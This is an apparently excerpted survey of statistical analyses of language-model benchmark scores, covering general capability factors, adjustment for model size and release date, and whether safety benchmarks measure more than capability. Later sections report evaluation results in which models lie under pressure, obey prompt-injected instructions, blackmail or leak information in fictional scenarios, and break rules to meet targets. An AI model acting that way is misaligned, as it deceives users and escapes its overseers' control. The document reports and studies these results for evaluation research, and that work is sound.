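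Rotation affects whether a general factor is visible. Ilić and Gignac specified one in their model, so it captured the variance shared by all the tests. Varimax rotation, which Maimon and colleagues favour, spreads shared variance over several factors. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, so a general tendency appears only in the correlations between factors.

The factors a study finds also depend on which models and tests it includes and how answers are scored. Burnell and colleagues mixed instruction-tuned models with base models and included direct tests of next-word prediction. Instruction tuning tends to lower scores on those tests, so this combination probably helped to separate language modelling from reasoning. Ruan and colleagues had no such tests among their eight benchmarks, so a language-modelling factor was unlikely to appear. In Maimon and colleagues' data, one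 LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored all 19 tasks that required written answers. Any bias in its scoring towards a particular style would add to the correlations among those tasks.

When a benchmark is saturated, meaning most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, which weakens its correlations with other benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, has a weight of 0.45 on PC1 in the five-benchmark analysis but 0.20 in the six-benchmark one. Its correlation with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is 0.04. Saturation, or chance in a sample of nine models, is a simpler explanation for these results than Krakauer's suggestion that models now leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters. That suggestion is doubtful because these benchmarks test models without tools.

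Missing scores restrict which models a researcher can analyse. Krakauer collected results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. Old models have no scores on the new benchmarks, and developers often stop reporting scores on the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks, and none predates 2023, so dropping models with missing scores also excludes every earlier model.

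### Has the general factor weakened?

PC1 explained 90% of the variance across those 19 models. Krakauer argues that this general factor has been weakening since early 2024 as developers pursue different specialities. When Krakauer analysed three periods separately on four benchmarks, PC1 explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% among four models released after that.

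The 64% is almost no evidence of a decline, because it is based on only four models. With so few models, PC1 would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer treats the result for this last era as descriptive only.

The earlier decline, from 92% to 80%, has better support. With five benchmarks and seven models in each era, the decline is from 92% to 77%, and PC1 passes parallel analysis in both eras. But a couple of unusual models could still change these figures substantially. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two eras, so some of the decline may come from benchmarks approaching their ceilings, which leaves less room for models to differ.

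Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing PC1 from the scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but removing PC1 produces negative correlations even without such a trade-off. PC1 weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. If K variables have equal variance and always sum to zero, their average correlation must be −1/(K − 1), which for five benchmarks is −0.25, almost exactly the average Krakauer observed.

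The pattern of the remaining correlations suggests a modest second dimension, although the sample is too small to establish it. Two difficult benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), still correlate at 0.59. HumanEval correlates at 0.53 with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

### An index built on one dimension

Some researchers assume a single dimension from the start. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

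expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with abilities of 130 and 150 should then score about 27% and 73%. With a slope of 0.3 they should score about 5% and 95%, so the steeper benchmark separates these two models better but saturates sooner.

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match the available scores. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, provided other models have scores on some of the benchmarks used for each. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude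 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This approach handles missing scores and saturation much better than PCA on a complete table, but it cannot show that capability has one dimension, because the formula assumes only one. A model with higher ability than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If one model is better at programming but worse at mathematics than another, the index treats part of that difference as error. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

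Some outside evidence suggests that the scale is useful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

A Bayesian version from 2026 replaces the single ability with four. Its formula has the same logistic shape, but each benchmark has a separate positive loading on each ability, and a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. The reason for the change is clearest when the test-takers include people, because a single ability scale cannot explain why most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions while many models show the opposite pattern.

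The four axes are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-axis model predicts held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, although some of the improvement probably comes from including people and the puzzles they find easy.

The scores alone do not determine the axes. Only 6% of the table has data, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on different sets of axes. They agreed only after the researchers required human experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and built in an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis. The legacy axis may also partly separate old tests from new ones, because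 the benchmarks that define it most purely have no results from any model newer than mid-2024.

### A proposal for regulators

PCA on benchmark scores could also be used in regulation. The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren recommend using PC1 to identify such models. They wrote the report as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

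A regulator would keep a table of benchmark scores for many models, standardise it and compute PC1. The weights give a formula for scoring any new model, and a reference model chosen by the regulator sets the threshold. In an example with 33 models and four benchmarks, PC1 explained 69% of the variance and gave the formula

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

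where each benchmark score is between 0 and 1, and the GPQA and MATH scores come from the harder questions in those sets. With GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. To save money, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing.

This use requires PC1 only to be a reasonable summary, not a real underlying ability. For that purpose, PCA adds little to an ordinary average, because the four standardised benchmarks have almost equal weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a simple average to correlate strongly with PC1, and they offer an equal-weight version as an alternative that would be easier to explain. GPQA has the largest coefficient in the formula mainly because its scores vary least in this table.

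The example also shows that errors in the data can affect the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the MATH questions and GPT-4o at 48%, which is surely a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the data as a proof of concept with many known failures. They found that dropping any one benchmark barely changed the ranking, but this check cannot detect a wrong score that stays in the table.

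They also describe limits that would remain even with clean data. Nobody has fully demonstrated that the components are interpretable, and the results depend on which models and benchmarks the regulator includes. They recommend updating both every six months. The method measures only general capability, and they leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models as a systemic risk. A model with exceptional skill in one dangerous field could fall below the threshold if its other scores were ordinary.

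## Does the general capability factor measure ability, model size or release date?

Larger and newer language models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, so a general factor might only separate large models from small ones, or new models from old ones, rather than reflect a broad ability. Researchers have checked this by removing the part of each score that size or release date predicts and analysing the rest. The correlations between benchmarks get weaker, but most of them remain.

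### Adjusting for size

Kearns makes the strongest case that the general factor is a proxy for size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted five factors, and the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network) predicted 47.4% of the variance in this factor. Burnell and colleagues had found a similar relationship in their 29 models, where the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with log size.

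Kearns adjusted for size by fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts each task's score from log parameter count, then subtracting the predictions. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. If the factor reflected only size, the correlations should have fallen to about zero.

These results are roughly what one would expect if size accounted for half of the variance in a general factor. Suppose a single factor produces correlations of 0.64 between tasks, and size predicts 47.4% of its variance. Removing size leaves 52.6% of the factor's variance, which lowers the covariance between two tasks from 0.64 to 0.337 and each task's variance from 1 to 0.697. The new correlation is 0.337/0.697, or 0.48, which matches the observed figure. Ability may explain the other half of the factor, but models of equal size also differ in their training data and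 release date. Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, also kept near-duplicate models in the data.

Kearns then proposes a "structured capabilities model", which keeps the factor model but lets size influence the factors:

f = w log(n) + u

Here f holds a model's factor values as before, n is its parameter count, w holds the effect of size on each factor, and u is the part of each factor that size does not predict. Before fitting the statistical model, Kearns also transforms the scores to correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and to straighten the S-shaped relationship between capability and score.

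The structured model has no dominant factor. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor is illusory. But Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores and no size term, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore split the factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The new factors are also still related to size, which predicts 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance. As with Burnell and colleagues' three factors, the correlations between them could also reflect a general ability.

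Kearns's prediction experiment gives better evidence about what the factors contain. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task, and predicted the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for the PCA method used in observational scaling laws. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from one task. Predictions from size alone had a much larger error of 3.561, so a model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information that its parameter count does not.

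### Adjusting for release date

Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, but release dates are public. In the set of 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that a linear time trend predicted 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer removed the trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the share of variance explained by PC1 fell from 90% to 77%. The original 90%, with nearly equal weights, implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the trend was removed. Krakauer gives that average as 0.82, but the number seems to belong to a different set of eight benchmarks.

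Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar analysis on newer models, using scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The analysis covered the 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. PC1 explained 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu still extracted three, because a single factor always explains 100% of the common variance. The first of the three explained 74.5% of the common variance, and release date predicted about half of the variance in its scores (R² = 0.505).

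Adjusting for date lowered the share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reported that the prediction failed. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold was based on misreading Kearns's change from 72% to 41% as the effect of adjusting for size. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large as the estimate.

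The first factor's share is also unstable. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration per model, and to 94.5% when Zhu analysed ranks instead of scores. Among the 58 configurations for which the amount of computation used in training (compute) is known, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute largely overlap. That could explain why adjusting for compute as well didn't lower the share further, but not why the drop became smaller. A share can rise even as the general factor shrinks, if the other factors shrink faster.

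Prediction again gives clearer evidence, which shows that benchmarks have something in common beyond release date. Zhu found that release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks that resemble paid work, while the average score on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77%. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for 44 recent systems. Scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs of systems in the right order, more than release date did.

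### Adjustment removes real progress too

Model size and release date are related to the causes of ability. Developers train larger models because they expect them to be more capable, and newer models benefit from better data, algorithms and training methods. This makes size and release date different from other confounds, which are usually separate from the property under study, as the length of an answer is separate from its quality.

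*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much training compute, release period and developer matter for MMLU-Pro scores, using a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Release period also mattered, since matching the performance of models from the end of the study would have taken 7.5 times more compute at the beginning. The data are observational, but experiments on scaling laws, in which researchers train similar models at different sizes, also indicate that scale improves performance.

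If scale makes models more able, and their ability raises all their scores, then adjusting for scale removes some of the real differences in ability. If models had a single ability that depended entirely on their size, adjusting for size would eliminate every correlation between scores, even though the ability was real. The correlations would also vanish if size improved ten unrelated skills separately, so a drop after adjustment cannot show whether there is one ability or many. Correlations that survive are more informative, because they mean that models of the same size or age still tend to be good or bad at many tasks together.

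The time trend also reflects more than progress. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family can seem better than another because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. If newer models have had more of this training, adjusting for date removes its effect along with the real improvement.

Whether to adjust for release date depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how far AI has advanced since 2023 should leave the date trend in, but a buyer choosing among current models should remove it. The simplest way, which Zhu recommends, is to compare models released around the same time.

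### Two tests of whether a benchmark adds anything

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks measure anything beyond the general factor. These benchmarks cover professional tasks, command-line work, banking procedures and the use of software tools. Zhu applied a structural test and a predictive test and got opposite results.

The structural test is whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after adjustment for date. They failed, since parallel analysis kept only one factor. The test was hard to pass because parallel analysis can miss factors that come after a large one. Before the adjustment, the second eigenvalue was 0.91 and would have needed to exceed 1.57 to be kept. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one, but so did a harder set of command-line tasks and a knowledge test that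 penalises wrong answers, which makes it hard to call that factor economic.

The predictive test leaves out one economic benchmark at a time and predicts it from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu compared several ways of summarising those eleven, re-estimating the factors on each training sample so that no information leaked from the test models. The table averages results over the four economic benchmarks, using the learning method that worked best for each set of predictors. Scores are standardised, so guessing the average for every model gives an error of about 1.

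| Predictors | Typical error (RMSE) | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors plus model details | 0.438 | 80% |

Using three factors instead of the average in ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The economic benchmarks passed this test.

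Both results can be right, because parallel analysis detects a second dimension only if it is large compared with chance, while even a small one can improve prediction. The predictive test also isn't specific to economic skills. Any useful information in the other benchmarks that their average misses can improve the result, and the gain was slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks, at 0.048. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu notes that leaving out all four together would be a sharper test.

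The first factor's poor result of 11% is not evidence against a general factor. The first factor holds 74.5% of the common variance only before rotation, and Zhu made the predictions with rotated factors. The scoring method also removes much of what each rotated factor shares with the other two, which is mostly the general variation. But because the first factor predicts so poorly, any set of predictors would look good next to it, so the average is the proper baseline.

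The three factors' advantage over the average also depends on the learning method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the average did. The squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times as much as it fell with ridge regression. Ridge is probably the better choice here, because 96 rows are few for tree methods, which made larger errors even when they used the average as the predictor. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method, so the evidence for extra dimensions is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

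Zhu recommends that anyone who builds a benchmark run both tests on it, and proposes that a benchmark which fails both is only measuring the progress trend again. That doesn't follow, because a benchmark could also fail both if it reflects the part of the general factor that survives adjustment for date. A test of an entirely new ability would fail too, since no other benchmark would share a factor with it or help to predict it. Zhu accepts that a test of a new ability needs comparison with something outside the leaderboard.

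### "Claudiness" and two explanations of the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second dimension that is easier to recognise. Epoch AI ran PCA on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filling in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models. PC1 explained about half the variance and had positive weights on science, mathematics, programming and game benchmarks. PC2 was borderline in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work and computer use, and its largest negative weights were on tests of video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

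Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, so "Anthropic versus OpenAI" would describe it just as well. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have exaggerated the contrast, because the models most similar to each other often come from the same developer.

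Epoch AI uses the result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do everything.

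Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, scores still rise and fall together because developers have put more work of every kind into newer models, and those with more money can do more of it. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps) and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

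High correlations between different subjects are little evidence for the deep world when the models tested were released years apart. Such models differ on almost any task, so the correlations would be high in either world. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of these benchmarks have results for models released years apart. The time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

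Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that developers have not trained for. In the deep world, scores on that skill should still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unrelated abilities seem more common than they are. Developers' heavy investment in specialised training environments for particular industries hints at the contingent world, where such training would be necessary, but that training might also help with other tasks.

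Experiments that change the models are more informative. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with an increase for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and PC1 of the new scores explained 86% of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains in agreement with a method that doesn't need the benchmarks' training sets.

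These results partly support each explanation. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from unequal preparation, so what developers choose to train for does affect the scores, as in the contingent world. With equal preparation, the models differed mainly along one dimension, as in the deep world. However, that dimension could still largely reflect size and age, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, which was released more than five years later.

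A more direct experiment would start with identical copies of one model, train each copy on a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. Size and release date would be the same for every copy. If training on mathematics also improved coding, video understanding and office work, that would support the deep explanation. If each copy improved only at its own skill, that would favor the contingent explanation.

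## Do safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability?

Models that score well on mathematics and general knowledge often score well on tests of ethics or truthfulness too, so some apparent progress in safety may only reflect the general capability factor. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses PCA to look for this overlap. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

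### Correlating safety scores with PC1

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, and standardised them. PC1 explained 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's score on PC1 as its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, where PC1 explained 78.3% of the variance, and found broadly similar results.

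| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
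| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

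Some of these results follow from what the tests contain. GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers had used them to study supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but both are ordinary tests of knowledge and comprehension. WMDP is also a knowledge test, with its scale reversed, and its correlation with capability (−0.88) is about as strong as QuALITY's (0.89). Ren and colleagues reasonably say that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable, but that doesn't mean WMDP measures something other than capability.

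### What a high correlation shows

Ren and colleagues infer that a safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability probably measures capability rather than a distinct safety property. Their strongest example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. It is the sum of calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated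 at 0.20.

Most safety benchmarks have no such formula, and for them a high correlation with capability may have other explanations. One is that capability can make behaviour safer. A medical assistant that recommends fewer dangerous doses because it knows more pharmacology is safer, and a good safety benchmark should reward it. Ren and colleagues themselves point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

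A shared cause could also raise both scores. Newer models tend to have had better pretraining and more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. But TruthfulQA still correlated at 0.70 with capability among the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, so later training can't be the whole explanation.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability also depends on which models are tested. In early studies of TruthfulQA, larger models did worse because they repeated more human misconceptions, but the trend reversed with still larger models. A researcher using the same questions could therefore have found a negative correlation one year and a strongly positive one a few years later.

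Ren and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the benchmarks being invalid. If a safety property improves whenever developers scale up their models, safety researchers can achieve more by working on problems that scaling won't fix. This is a good reason to follow their recommendation that new benchmarks report their correlation with capability. But a rank correlation doesn't show how safe the best models are. It could be 0.9 even if every model failed at least a third of the test, and scaling might not fix those remaining failures.

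### How adjustment can discard a real gain

One response is to adjust safety scores for capability. Suppose a model's safety score is

S = 0.8C + 0.6U

where C is capability and U is everything else that affects the score. If C and U are uncorrelated and each has variance one, S also has variance one and correlates with capability at 0.8, about the same as ETHICS or TruthfulQA. Adjusting for capability leaves 0.6U, which has 36% of the original variance. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 can therefore still contain a good deal of other information, although U includes noise and the effects of question format as well as any separate safety property.

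Suppose a developer raises C by one standard deviation. The safety score rises by 0.8 and the adjusted score doesn't change. The adjustment correctly removes a false gain if C only makes the test easier to pass, but it discards a real gain if C makes the model safer, as in the medical example. The data are identical in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from the correlation which one is true.

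The correlation also depends on how much the models in the sample vary in capability, as it does for capability benchmarks. Halving the standard deviation of capability to 0.5 would lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.55.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, found that adjusting a score by subtracting the part that surface features predict can help or harm. They tested a reward model, which is trained on human choices to predict which response people prefer, on correct and buggy code. They varied only the comments and documentation, which they knew were irrelevant to correctness. The adjustment reduced the effect of formatting by about 0.12 and changed the margin between correct and buggy code by less than 0.01. They had no such control when they tested question-answering and language-inference data. There, the adjustment improved agreement with human labels on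 examples where surface features were misleading, but whenever it did, agreement over the full dataset fell.

The equivalent experiment for safety would compare two versions of one base model, with and without a safety technique. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would stick to this comparison once a benchmark became popular. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, such as the pure calibration error.

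### Separating honesty from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is intended to mislead. For each of 1,500 examples, they give the model a reason to make a false statement, such as a press release that needs a favourable figure. Separately, they ask it neutral questions about the same fact several times to establish what it believes. An LLM judge extracts the answer from each response. Honesty depends on whether the statement under pressure matches the belief, and accuracy on whether the belief matches the truth. A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest.

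Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). Some highly capable models lied often, with Grok 2 lying in 63% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%.

The scoring rule may account for part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a belief. If the first has beliefs about 50% of the facts and the second about 90%, their honesty scores are 0.75 and 0.55. Ren and colleagues found that larger models do give consistent answers more often, so the scoring rule puts them at some disadvantage. Scoring only the examples where a model has a consistent belief would be fairer.

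An intervention also suggests that the MASK score reflects more than knowledge. Adding an instruction to be honest, which contained no new facts, raised Llama 2 7B's score by about 12 percentage points. MASK therefore seems to measure a tendency that TruthfulQA misses, although the exact correlation with scale is less certain.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Newer safety benchmarks often test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, an attack called prompt injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

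R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

This score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

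The choice of metric also changes how strongly R-Judge scores correlate with capability. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, and balanced accuracy averages specificity and recall. The correlations come from 20 models.

| R-Judge metric | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
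| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A researcher could use the same answers to report that R-Judge mostly tracks capability or that it hardly does. Sample size also matters. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between specificity and MMLU among the first nine models they tested.

R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but had the worst specificity on R-Judge. Part of its high AgentHarm score may come from incompetence, because it is one of the weaker models in the group and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Wang and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation among the 18 was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18,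 a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

Wang and colleagues also ran PCA on five scores for the 18 models: the three safety scores (with specificity for R-Judge), MMLU and GPQA. With Pearson correlations, PC1 explained 48.7% of the variance, and AgentHarm's loading had the opposite sign to the other four, which could be read as "capability versus refusal". With rank correlations, PC1 explained 40.8%, and parallel analysis kept no factors. PC1's eigenvalue was about 2.4 with Pearson correlations and 2.0 with rank correlations, on either side of a chance threshold of about 2.2, so the result depends on the type of correlation, a minor technical choice. Leaving out Meta's models also reversed the sign of AgentHarm's loading. The paper makes no claim about an underlying factor, which is the right decision with 18 models.

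Some safety benchmark scores contain information beyond general capability. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, from 19 models). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this result supports calling what they share "compliance with harmful requests" rather than "safety". Models of similar capability also behaved very differently in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the more capable models, the share of safe decisions ranged from 1% to 100%. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour in these scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but −0.16 after Wang and colleagues added 19 more.

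Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report even less agreement between benchmarks' rankings of 12 newer models. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet performance targets. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Ten of the 11 models with complete results tied at zero on InjecAgent, which weakens this evidence of disagreement.

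The AgentDojo results are also odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the injected instructions every time, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, obeyed them least often. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. A scale reversed by mistake would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues did check that the rankings agreed across most of AgentDojo's settings, but that check could not detect a reversed scale.

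### Correlations among newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest update to the capability correlations, reports mixed results. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but the average difference in the size of the correlations was only 0.04, and 0.06 among models released since October 2024. The correlations with capability were strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

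The evidence is clearer for one benchmark, BBQ, which asks questions about social situations, some of which have no answer in the text. If the text doesn't say whether Maria or John is strong, a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). But BBQ was the only bias benchmark in this set of 56 that OpenAI and Anthropic reported when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

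Other recent estimates vary widely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous actions when they have the means, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between a proposed general factor of alignment and the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability scale, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

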